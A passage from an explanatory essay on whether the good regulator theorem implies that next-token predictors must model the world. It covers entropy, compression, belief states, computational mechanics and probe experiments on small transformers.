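A fairer comparison would give the predictor an outcome like the hunter's hit or miss. Suppose the predictor must guess a single next token, and let Z be 0 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong. Two contexts, A and B, are equally common. The next token is 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B.

| What the guesser names | How often it is wrong | H(Z), in bits |
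|---|---|---|
| the likelier token in each context | 15% | 0.610 |
| the unlikelier token in each context | 85% | 0.610 |
| always 1 | 45% | 0.993 |
| the token itself, having seen it | 0% | 0 |

The sensible guesser names 1 in context A and 0 in context B, so it is wrong 10% of the time in A and 20% in B. The perverse guesser names 0 in A and 1 in B. It has the same H(Z), because entropy depends on the two probabilities, not on which one is the probability of success. Among guessers who see only the context, these two tie for the lowest H(Z) but produce different distributions of outcomes, so the 1970 proof's assumption that all the best regulators produce the same distribution fails here.

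The lowest possible log loss here, H(X|C), is 0.595 bits, the average of 0.469 for context A and 0.722 for context B. The entropy of the error, H(Z), is slightly higher, at 0.610 bits. Anyone who knows the context and the guessing rule can work out the token from the error and the error from the token, so within a context the two have the same entropy. Ignoring the context can't lower the entropy of the error, so H(Z) is at least H(X|C) for any guesser who sees only the context. (With a larger vocabulary, this holds if Z records how the token differed from the guess, not just whether it did.) The remaining 0.014 bits arise because errors are twice as common in context B, so learning that the guess was wrong also gives a little information about the context.

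Only the last guesser in the table gets below that floor. It does so by copying, which it can do because it knows the state perfectly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* names this assumption of perfect knowledge as one of the theorem's two main restrictions, and no predictor meets it.

### A city that is reliably full of garbage

In a comment under Wentworth's post, one reader gave an example similar to the perverse guesser. Streets tend to fill with garbage, and a regulator can clean them, but chance events sometimes undo its work. If it does nothing, the streets are full of garbage every day. If cleaning leaves the streets clear on 80% of days, H(Z) is 0.72 bits with cleaning and 0 without, so by the theorem's standard the better regulator does nothing. The reader admitted that the role of chance conflicts with Conant and Ashby's assumption that R and S determine the outcome.

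Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy is the same as high value, which is right but doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the theorem to a system that predicts well. The problem arises because, as a third commenter pointed out, minimizing H(Z) is the same as maximizing expected utility when the utility of each outcome z is log p(z), so an outcome gets higher utility simply for being more common.

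Wentworth defended the entropy criterion by arguing that one can choose which variable's entropy to minimize, and gave a construction that turns any bounded utility into an entropy. The construction subtracts a constant so that the utility U is always negative, then attaches random coin flips to each result, with a total entropy of −U bits. A result with a utility of −3 gets three fair flips, and one with −2.4 gets two fair flips and a biased one with an entropy of 0.4 bits. Worse results then bring more randomness, so a regulator that minimizes entropy has a reason to avoid them.

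Log loss suits this construction well because the utility, log₂ q(X), is never above zero, so there is no constant to subtract. With the best forecast for the coin, a 1 gets a single biased flip with 0.515 bits of entropy, and a 0 gets a fair flip and a biased one with 1.737 bits in total. The average is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits, which equals the log loss.

A reader found a problem with the general case. The total entropy is the entropy of the results plus the entropy of the flips attached to them, so a regulator might lower it by making its results more predictable without making them any better. The reader proposed adjusting the amount of randomness by the log-probability of each result, but the utility then depends on probabilities that the regulator is changing.

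A passive predictor doesn't need the remedy, because it cannot make the text more uniform. Let the outcome consist of the context, the next token and the flips. Then

H(Z) = H(C, X) + log loss,

and the forecast has no effect on H(C, X). In the coin example, where there is no context, the best forecast gives a total of 1.76 bits and a forecast of 0.9 gives 1.98. Any reduction in log loss is a reduction in H(Z) of exactly the same size. So there is an outcome whose entropy a predictor minimizes in training, though someone has to invent it, since nobody flips coins when training a network.

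This doesn't make the theorem apply. Wentworth conceded that the 1970 proof does not work with the construction. The flips add randomness, so R and S no longer determine Z. One could move the randomness into S, as a list of random numbers drawn in advance, but the regulator has access to all of S, so it would then copy the next token every time and there would be no flips.

### Compression and the residue

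Predictive coding offers a much less artificial way to see a predictor as a regulator. Engineers have long used it for sound and pictures. The sender and receiver of a signal run the same predictor. The sender transmits only the difference between the signal and the prediction, and the receiver adds the prediction back. The predictor cancels part of the signal's variation, much as the hunter's aim cancels the bird's movement, and leaves a smaller residue to transmit.

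In the two contexts above, let S be the token, R the guess and Z the residue, which is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so R and S together determine Z. If the guess is always 0, the residue is the token itself, with an entropy of 0.993 bits. Guessing the likelier token lowers this to 0.610 bits. The perverse guesser gives the same entropy, which is acceptable here because a receiver who knows the rule can undo a guess that is usually wrong as easily as one that is usually right. In this case, unusually, low entropy is close to what the engineer wants, regardless of which outcomes are common.

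The premise about access still fails, and the scheme requires it to fail. If the sender's guess simply copied the token, the residue would always be 0. The receiver doesn't have the token, so it could not make the same guess and would learn nothing from the transmission.

Arithmetic coding is a more efficient way to compress text with a language model, and it uses the whole forecast. It gives each possible text its own stretch of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as the probability that the model assigns to the text. The code is a binary number that picks out that stretch, and a narrower stretch takes more digits. A text to which the model gives probability P needs about −log₂ P bits, which is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For this reason, *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes the usual training objective of language models as maximum compression. Mazor and colleagues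 show that the average code is at most 2 bits longer than the model's log loss on a complete text. A thousand tosses of the 0.7 coin take about 881 bits with the best forecast. With a forecast of 0.9 they take about 1,103 bits, more than the 1,000 needed to write the tosses out.

People who run training at the leading laboratories also describe it as compression. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the process behind modern AI is training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses the information in text.

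But better compression shortens the code without lowering its entropy. The receiver can recover the text exactly from a lossless code, so the whole code has the same entropy as the text, however good the predictor is. Replacing a token with its residue likewise leaves its joint entropy with the context unchanged, at 1.595 bits in the example. The residue's own entropy is lower than the token's only because the guess has removed most of what the token had in common with the context. So a predictor can lower H(Z) if Z is a single residue, but not if Z is the whole compressed file. In that case H(Z) is the same for every lossless predictor, and the theorem's criterion doesn't distinguish good predictors from bad ones.

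Good compression does not always provide good prediction either. Mazor and colleagues prove that a compressor can be turned into an equally good next-token predictor if the compressor is *monotone*, meaning that its codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts. Without that condition, the conversion can fail badly if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. For example, each document might consist of a long scrambled string followed by the short key from which a program computed it. A compressor can read to the end and keep only the key, but a predictor has to forecast the string before it reaches the key. If the scrambling is good, no feasible predictor does noticeably better than chance on the string.

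## Does a repaired version of the theorem cover predictors?

The 1970 proof doesn't apply to a language model because it assumes that the regulator has full access to the state S and that success means low entropy. Wentworth replaces both assumptions in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. The regulator now receives an observation O, which may leave S uncertain, and succeeds by maximizing expected utility, whatever utilities are assigned to the outcomes. Wentworth proves a weak result about how a regulator acts and a stronger one about what it has to store.

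### Acting on the posterior

The weak result concerns the posterior over S, meaning the probability of each state given what the regulator has observed. Suppose a gardener must decide whether to cover a plant for the night. Covering it takes one unit of effort, and frost would destroy an uncovered plant, a loss of ten units. On some evenings the radio forecast is a 30% chance of frost. On others the radio is broken, but the sky is clear, which in that garden also means a 30% chance. Leaving the plant uncovered has an expected loss of 3 units either way, so the gardener has no reason to treat the two evenings differently.

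In general, a regulator can pick its act separately for each observation o, as the act r with the highest value of

Σ p(s|o) · U(r, s),

where U(r, s) is the expected utility of doing r in state s. The observation enters only through the posterior p(s|o), so two observations with the same posterior pose the same problem. If several acts tie for best, choosing different ones for the two observations is needless variation, which Conant and Ashby also excluded. The simplest optimal act is therefore a function of the posterior. When O reveals S completely, this reduces to the 1970 conclusion that R = h(S).

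Wentworth was unsure whether the same holds for entropy. H(Z) depends on the whole distribution of outcomes, so the best act for one observation can depend on what the regulator does after other observations. In January 2025, Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the same result holds for entropy, even if chance affects the outcome after R and S are settled.

Suppose that on observation o a regulator does r₁ with probability λ and r₂ otherwise, and hold its behaviour on all other observations fixed. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture,

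λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂,

where P₁ is what results if the regulator always does r₁ on o, and P₂ is what results if it always does r₂. The entropy of a mixture is higher than the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, unless the parts are identical. So if P₁ and P₂ differ, dropping one of the acts lowers H(Z). If they are the same, the randomness has no effect, and the simplest regulator does without it. Two observations with the same posterior work the same way, because acting differently on them amounts to randomizing. Harwood's proof also does without the 1970 assumption that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

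Harwood's version removes the objection about access. The observation can be the context C, the act can be the forecast q, and the state can be the next token X. But a useless forecaster then minimizes the entropy H(Z). A network that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability scores log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, every time. Its score never varies, so H(Z) is 0, the lowest possible value. The theorem requires the forecast to be a function of the posterior, and a constant forecast meets that requirement.

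If the utility in Wentworth's version is log₂ q(X), the optimal forecast q is the posterior over the next token X. But this already follows from log loss being strictly proper, so the theorem adds nothing here.

S could be something more interesting, such as the situation that the text describes. If the next token depends on the context only through that situation, the optimal forecast is a function of the posterior over situations, but that function may discard almost all of the information in the posterior. If the next token also depends on the context directly, for instance because a writer avoids repeating a word, S has to include the context too. Harwood also stresses that these results, like the original theorem, concern only a regulator's behaviour and not its internal structure.

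### When a regulator has to store a model

The gardener covers a plant worth ten whether the chance of frost is 30% or 90%, so the act reveals little about the posterior. Suppose the gardener hears the forecast in the morning, writes a note and forgets the rest. In the evening the gardener finds out which plant is outside and decides from the note alone. If it is always the plant worth ten, a note reading "cover" is enough for both forecasts. If it is sometimes a plant worth two, covering that plant is worthwhile at 90%, where the expected loss is 1.8, but not at 30%, where it is 0.6. The note must then distinguish 30% from 90%, though it need not record whether the 30% came from the radio or the sky.

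Wentworth's stronger theorem has this form. Early data O arrive, and the regulator keeps a summary M of them. Later data Y then select the problem it faces, and it acts on M and Y. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* ends with four conditions:

1. The regulator acts optimally, in the sense of expected utility.
2. Information arrives in stages, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it acts.
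3. Storage is costly, so M holds as little information as optimal action allows.
4. The later problems are varied. For any two early observations with different posteriors over S, at least one value of Y calls for different acts.

Under these conditions M is equivalent to the posterior over S, with exactly one value of M for each posterior. If two observations give the same posterior, the regulator faces the same problem whatever Y is, so the smallest M doesn't distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, they require different actions for some Y, and a regulator with the same M for both couldn't take both actions. (Wentworth assumes a unique optimal policy to keep the proof short.) If condition 3 fails, the argument about different posteriors still holds, so M must still distinguish them, but it can also contain any amount of other information.

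Unlike the earlier results, this one concerns the inside of the regulator. It is still modest, because the gardener could write "blue" for 30% and "red" for 90%. One commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that very different systems can lead to the same M, so M alone does not reveal the posterior. The posterior can be worked out from M and the regulator's rule for acting on M. Someone who found the note "blue" would have to watch which plants the gardener covered to learn that it meant 30%. Wentworth described the theorem as a side project and thought it more promising to ask when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its system.

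Wentworth expected the theorem to apply to most network architectures in use, given some care in deciding what plays each role. For a language model, M could be the trained weights, with the training text as the early data and the context of each later prediction as Y. These contexts vary widely, but log loss doesn't penalize storage. Developers fix the number of weights in advance, and training can use all of them, so the weights may hold passages of the training text word for word. M could instead be the network's internal activity partway through a text. This is closer to what people mean when they say that a model keeps track of a situation, and one commenter tried to derive this version.

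### Sourbut's derivation

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that networks trained on next-token prediction carry belief states in their internal activity. A belief state is the posterior over the hidden states of the process that produces the data, given the text so far. Oliver Sourbut, in a May 2024 comment on the blog post of the same title, called this a straightforward consequence of the good regulator theorem and asked what else a sufficient world model could be in this case.

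Adam Shai replied that the theorem seemed to concern the process that generates the data, while the networks represented an observer's changing beliefs about that process. Another reader noted that the theorem doesn't imply that a simple linear function can read those beliefs from the network, and Sourbut agreed that this part was new. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a co-author of the work, thought the original theorem was nonsense but accepted that Wentworth had a nontrivial version. He asked for a precise statement of how the result follows.

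Sourbut gave a quick derivation. At step t the process has a hidden state Sₜ, which produces the token Xₜ and leads to Sₜ₊₁. The predictor computes its internal state Mₜ from Mₜ₋₁ and Xₜ. From Mₜ it makes a forecast qₜ₊₁, and the score Zₜ₊₁ compares that forecast with Xₜ₊₁. The argument then has four steps:

1. Group the hidden state, token, forecast and score of step t + 1 into one outcome.
2. This outcome depends on Sₜ and Mₜ, and Mₜ gets its information from Mₜ₋₁ and Xₜ. That is the diagram of a regulator with imperfect information about Sₜ.
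3. So Mₜ must model p(Sₜ | Mₜ₋₁, Xₜ).
4. Repeating the argument back to the start, Mₜ must model p(Sₜ | M₀, X₁, …, Xₜ), which is the belief state.

Step 3 does not follow. Wentworth's weak result makes the forecast a function of the posterior but does not determine Mₜ. The score at step t + 1 requires only that Mₜ fix the probabilities of the next token, and different belief states can give the same probabilities. In the post's example, a process repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who has seen nothing gives each of the three hidden states probability 1/3, so 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. They are also equally likely for an observer who has seen 101 and knows that the random digit is next. If the next digit is 1, the first observer gives 0 a probability of 2/3 for the digit after it, while the second is certain that digit will be 0.

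The later scores can repair the derivation if Mₜ is all that the predictor keeps of the past. Suppose two contexts lead to the same Mₜ. The predictor will then make the same forecasts after both, whatever tokens follow. If those forecasts are optimal, they equal the true probability of each token given everything before it. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of these probabilities, so any given continuation has the same probability after either context. Contexts with different distributions over future text must therefore have different values of Mₜ. The smallest Mₜ has the same value for all contexts that share a distribution, so it is equivalent to the distribution over future text.

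This is close to Wentworth's stronger theorem but is not an instance of it. In Wentworth's formulas, Y is independent of S and O, so it selects a problem without providing evidence about the state. Later tokens both select a problem and provide evidence about the state. The argument from products doesn't require Y to be independent and doesn't need to mention regulators. The same result also follows from computational mechanics, the theory of prediction that Shai and colleagues used.

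### Do the four conditions hold?

Text arrives in stages, one token at a time, so it meets the second condition. If S is the future text, later tokens also provide the required variety. When two contexts have different distributions over future text, the correct forecasts differ after some continuation, and log loss penalizes a predictor that makes the same forecast for both.

The variety depends on the predictor seeing each token before it forecasts the next. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) considers four equally likely sequences: DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The first letter determines whether the second and third letters are the same or different. A predictor that sees only the first letter and must forecast the other two separately should give 50–50 odds for each, whether the first letter is D or S. It can therefore merge D and S without predicting any worse. Language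 models are trained as next-token predictors, so they see the second letter before they forecast the third, and then they need to know whether the sequence began with D or S.

The first condition, optimality, holds only approximately. Log loss was still falling in OpenAI's 2026 models, so the earlier models were not optimal, and Wentworth's theorem has no version for nearly optimal regulators. A nearly optimal model can ignore a rare distinction because doing so adds very little loss. If two equally common contexts differ only in the answer to a question that comes up one time in a thousand, a model that merges them has to give each answer a probability of one half instead of being certain. This adds one bit of loss when the question comes up and 0.001 bits on average. One of Wentworth's readers conceded that the variety condition might not strictly hold in practice, and proposed that a network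 stores whatever has mattered to its performance so far.

Experiments with the board game Othello fit this weaker claim. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes networks trained to predict moves and then fine-tuned to output the board. The boards they produced were often wrong, but the set of legal next moves each board implied was often exactly right. Two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different moves later, so an optimal predictor with limited memory would have to distinguish them. The networks seem to have learned the features of the board that matter for the next move much better than the rest.

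### Attention and the cost of storage

The requirement to store as little as possible is the condition that fails most clearly. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward an internal state of fixed size. Anything it doesn't keep in that state is lost, so it resembles the gardener with the note. But the state's size is fixed rather than minimized, so it may hold more than it needs. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at every earlier position in the context, so their memory grows with the text. Teoh and colleagues argue that this removes any inherent pressure to compress the past into a compact state, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same reason for adding an extra training objective.

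Hu and colleagues prove that a perfect next-token predictor need not compress. Their example has two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The best possible predictor has a loss of one bit on the first letter and none afterwards. They construct a predictor that achieves this even though it produces the same internal vector after A as after B. The shared vector is enough to predict the second letter, because C follows both. After C, the predictor uses the first letter again to produce different vectors for AC and BC, and predicts the third letter with certainty. The vector after the first letter is not a belief state, because it doesn't contain the information needed to predict the whole future. A recurrent network that merged A and B could not recover the difference, so it would have a loss of one bit on the third letter.

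Counting the transformer's entire memory as M doesn't help. That memory is sufficient for prediction, but it includes a record of every token, so it is far from the smallest summary. With that record available, the transformer doesn't need a separate summary. Shai and colleagues' post reports something similar in trained networks. In some experiments, the belief states were spread over earlier layers and poorly represented in the last one, which they attribute to belief states that share the same next-token forecast. *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, finds intermediate representations in transformers that are related to an optimal predictor's belief states but distinct from them, and attributes the difference to the architecture.

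Transformers may still prepare information for later use without being forced to. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models so that the loss on later tokens could not influence computation at earlier positions. On an artificial task designed to test this, they found clear evidence that ordinary training makes a network compute things early that are useful only later. On natural language, the results suggested that the computation that helps with the current token is mostly the same computation that helps with later ones, though advance preparation increased with model size.

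A transformer trained on taxi routes learned to choose legal turns without forming a minimal summary of the route. Teoh and colleagues used 91 million random routes through Manhattan, each written as a list of turns. The rest of a route depends only on the current intersection and the destination, so a model with a minimal summary would continue identically after any two routes that agree on both. After ordinary next-token training, the transformer's preferred next turn was always legal, but it gave identical continuations for only 65% of such pairs. Choosing a legal turn is easier than matching the true probabilities, so this failure could reflect imperfect prediction as well as the lack of any penalty for storing extra information.

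Teoh and colleagues then restored the pressure by adding a second objective, under which a small auxiliary network must predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if both objectives are met perfectly, the internal state is a belief state. The share of identical continuations rose only to 71%, while the effective number of dimensions the internal states occupied fell more sharply, from 160 to 53. But another method without this guarantee, which trains a network to predict several tokens at once, reduced the number to 58, so the fall is weak evidence of belief states.

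Comparisons between architectures somewhat support the storage argument. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes networks that learned to predict the moves of an agent on a line with five positions. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on small sets of arbitrary labels for the positions and measured how consistently it treated different move sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48, a simple recurrent network 0.57 and an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, 0.78. All of them made only legal moves. The order was different for Othello, where the transformer scored highest of the trained networks, at 0.70, but a transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71.

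### What would the summary be a model of?

If a recurrent predictor met all the conditions, its summary M would be equivalent to a posterior over future text. M would include information about the physical world only to the extent that the state of the world changes the distribution of that text.

Suppose an office printer logs "OK" or "FAULT", and a fault is either a jam or a lack of paper. After one context the odds are 80–20 in favour of a jam, and after another they are 20–80. If both kinds of fault last equally long and the log never records the cause, the future text has the same distribution after both contexts, so the smallest M merges them. If a technician later types the cause into the log, the distributions differ and M has to preserve the odds, even though the printer itself is the same.

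In symbols, with W for the state of the world,

p(future text | C) = Σ p(w|C) · p(future text | C, w).

An optimal predictor needs the left side. It needs the full posterior p(w|C) only if different posteriors always give different distributions over futures. This holds for the process that emits 0, 1 and a random digit, so Sourbut's conclusion is right for a recurrent predictor of that process with the smallest possible state, but not in general. As Shai and colleagues note, infinitely many hidden processes produce the same distribution of text. For example, one could split the printer's jammed state into two that behave identically, and no amount of log data would distinguish them.

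*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes a less artificial case, a transformer that learned to predict the positions of simulated planets almost perfectly. When the researchers fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. An ideal predictor would share part of this failure, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, and the positions carry almost no information about that mass. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulated planets do not pull on one another. But the data do contain each planet's distance from the sun, and three of the five fitted laws left it out.

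The summary would also contain much that has no physical counterpart. To predict detective stories well, M has to distinguish contexts where Sherlock Holmes is in Baker Street from those where he has gone to Dartmoor, though there was no real Holmes to regulate or observe. If most writers give the same wrong height for a mountain, the forecast with the lowest loss assigns that height the most probability.

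## What must a good predictor of text represent?

Computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, deals with prediction directly and makes no use of regulators. It begins by sorting contexts according to the futures they imply. Two contexts c and c′ belong to the same group if

p(future text | c) = p(future text | c′)

for every possible continuation. Each group is a *causal state*. (Despite the name, the definition involves only probabilities.)

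In 2001 Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the causal states are the minimal sufficient statistic for the future. A statistic is anything one can compute from the context. It is sufficient if it allows as good a forecast of the future as the whole context does, and minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic. Causal states are sufficient by construction. They are minimal because a summary that merged contexts with different futures would give the wrong forecast for at least one of them. A recurrent predictor's memory must separate such contexts for the same reason.

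Shai and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that transformers, like recurrent networks, must hold everything about the past that bears on the future. They consider this much less obvious for transformers than for recurrent networks.

A causal state depends only on the probabilities of the text, while a belief state also depends on which hidden process one assumes. Different belief states can imply the same probabilities for future text, as with the printer that never logs the cause of a fault. In the small processes below, different belief states always imply different probabilities, so belief states and causal states correspond one to one.

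### Zero, one, random

The process that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit has three hidden states, named 0, 1 and R after what each emits next. Suppose an observer knows the rule but starts watching at a random moment, so each state has probability 1/3. The first digit is a 1. State 0 could not have emitted it. State 1 always emits a 1 and moves to state R, so R gets a weight of 1/3. State R emits a 1 half the time and moves to state 0, so 0 gets a weight of 1/6. Dividing each weight by the total of 1/2 gives a belief of 2/3 for R and 1/3 for 0.

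If the second digit is also a 1, the process cannot have been in state 0. It was in R, so it is now in state 0, and the observer is certain of this. The general rule is

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ 1),

where b is the row of current probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances of emitting x while moving from one given state to another, and the final 1 is a column of ones, which adds up the weights. Applying the rule to every possible text gives just seven beliefs:

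| Digits seen | State 0 | State 1 | State R | Forecast that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 00 or 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 or 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these beliefs give the same forecast of 1/2 for the next digit but different forecasts for the next two digits. Before any digits appear, the next two are 00, 01, 10 or 11 with probabilities 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. After 01, they are 00 or 10 with equal probability.

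The table also shows why predicting can take more states than generating. The process has three states, but the predictor needs seven. Four of them matter only while the predictor is working out which state the process is in, and that takes at most three digits. Strictly, the theory defines causal states for unlimited pasts, so only the three certain beliefs count as causal states. Shai and colleagues conclude that a good predictor has to learn both how the process works and how to infer its current state from the text.

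### Looking for beliefs in a network

To test this, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state has one token that the process emits 85% of the time on arriving there. An observer who sees only the tokens never becomes certain of the state. Every belief the observer can reach can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and these points form a fractal.

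The network had four layers and read at most ten tokens. At each position in the text, a transformer carries forward a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Here the list had 64 numbers. For every possible context, Shai and colleagues recorded the list a after the last layer and computed the correct belief b by the rule above. They then looked for one matrix W and one vector c such that

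b ≈ Wa + c

for all contexts at once. This is a *linear probe*. It can only weight the network's numbers and add them up, so it has little scope to do the inference itself.

The probe's output reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The match was poor early in training and improved as the log loss fell. It remained good when the probe was fitted on 20% of the contexts and tested on the rest. A probe fitted after the beliefs were shuffled among the contexts put every point at the centre of the triangle, so the fractal does not come from the fitting procedure. One reader suspected that the fractal came from how the picture was drawn, but withdrew the objection after learning that a linear projection of the residual stream produces it directly.

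A commenter called Nisan raised a more serious problem, which is that in Mess3 the belief and the next-token forecast are linearly related. With the numbers above, the chance that the next token is A is

0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in A's state),

and the same holds for B and C. Anyone who knows the forecast can therefore recover the belief, and a probe that finds one has found the other. Since the network's whole task is to compute the forecast, the result would show little more than that training worked. (It was not quite guaranteed even so. The softmax rule at the end of the network takes exponentials, so the network needs a linear layout of log-probabilities, not of the probabilities themselves.)

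In the paper that followed the post, Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. For each pair of beliefs, they measured the distance between the network's representations. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these distances, and distances between the forecasts for only 31%, so the network had kept distinctions it did not need to forecast the next bit.

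This is the better evidence, but the test was also more permissive. No single layer contained the beliefs, so the probe had to read all the layers together, which gave it several times as many inputs. There are also only 2,046 strings of up to ten bits, compared with 88,572 strings of up to ten Mess3 tokens. The shuffling and hold-out controls were run on Mess3.

Good prediction also doesn't require a linear representation of beliefs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without one. When asked under the post whether the trained network uses the beliefs their probe found, Shai replied that they had not yet tried altering those beliefs inside the network to see whether its predictions changed.

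### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

The updating rule works through a text one token at a time, each belief depending on the last. Attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a transformer with a single layer does instead. It starts from the long-run probability of each hidden state and adds a separate correction for each token in the context:

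P(S) + Σ [P(S | token n places back) − P(S)].

The sum runs over the tokens so far. For one of their networks, the hidden state moved to each of the other states with probability 0.15, and each state produced its most likely token with probability 0.6. A token's influence is therefore multiplied by 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 for each step back. The trained network's attention weights followed this decay closely and depended very little on which tokens were present.

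Adding separate corrections ignores how the tokens bear on one another, so it is not Bayesian updating. After a long run of A's in this process, the sum gives a probability of about 0.93 for A's state, while Bayes' rule gives 0.82. Plotted in the triangle, the results of attention form a fractal visibly different from the true one. The rest of the layer then transforms these results into something close to the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues find that later layers in deeper networks refine these beliefs further.

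This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the theory predicted the attention weights and the vectors that attention adds, as well as what a probe can read from the result. But the process is again Mess3, so the evidence describes how a network computes a belief equivalent to its forecast.

### Many hidden variables, and more natural text

Language has far more hidden variables than Mess3, and each one multiplies the number of joint states. Shai and colleagues concede that for natural language, or even a board game, a full belief state would not fit in the residual stream. A network could possibly get around this by keeping a separate belief about each variable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the separate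 processes. A joint belief varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks' activity came to occupy about 10 dimensions, with each process represented in its own set of directions. When the processes depended on one another in a way that separate beliefs cannot capture, the networks still began with separate beliefs and added dimensions later in training.

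In these experiments, each part's belief corresponds one-to-one with the forecast for that part, so Nisan's objection applies here too. The result concerns how networks arrange predictive information, and does not test whether they keep more information than they need for the next forecast.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that when a ready-made language model, rather than a specially trained network, reads output from a process with three hidden states, a linear probe can recover the correct belief about the current state. How much this result implies depends on the process. If the hidden state changes slowly and each token is only a weak clue to it, a good predictor has to combine evidence from a long stretch of text. But if the latest token nearly identifies the state, a table of which token tends to follow which predicts almost as well.

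Nobody can compute the correct belief for ordinary English, because its hidden process is unknown. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable to text generated by a language model. At each token, one of eight small biases, arranged in a ring, acted on the model's internal activity. The active bias usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter network on the resulting 400,000 documents and probed it for the correct belief about which bias was active.

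The probe accounted for 49% of the variation in the correct belief. Its best guess was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the writer's probabilities and 12.5% for random guessing. On the same documents, a probe of a second network, trained on text in which the bias jumped to any of the other seven at random, accounted for 41% of the variation. Most of what the first probe found therefore comes from recognizing the current bias from recent words. The other 8 points come from having learned the ring, and they disappeared, as expected, in the part of each document before the first switch. This is modest evidence that training on prediction teaches a network how a hidden variable changes, and it covers only one of the very many variables in the text.

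### Legal turns on an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues judged networks by their outputs in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) and reached a much less favourable result. They considered worlds with a finite number of states, where the current state determines which tokens are legal, and the state and token together determine the next state. They proved that if a model gives positive probability to exactly the legal tokens after every legal sequence, it has recovered the whole set of legal sequences. But a model can be nearly right about the next token without tracking the state at all. In their example, two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns, where a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet if the grid has 1,000 rows, it is right about which moves are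 legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose columns at random, its log loss is also close to the lowest possible.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Their *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their *distinction* test takes sequences that lead to different states and measures precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

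They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections on their map. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random routes.

| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, lengths altered | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
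| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with random detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with random detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

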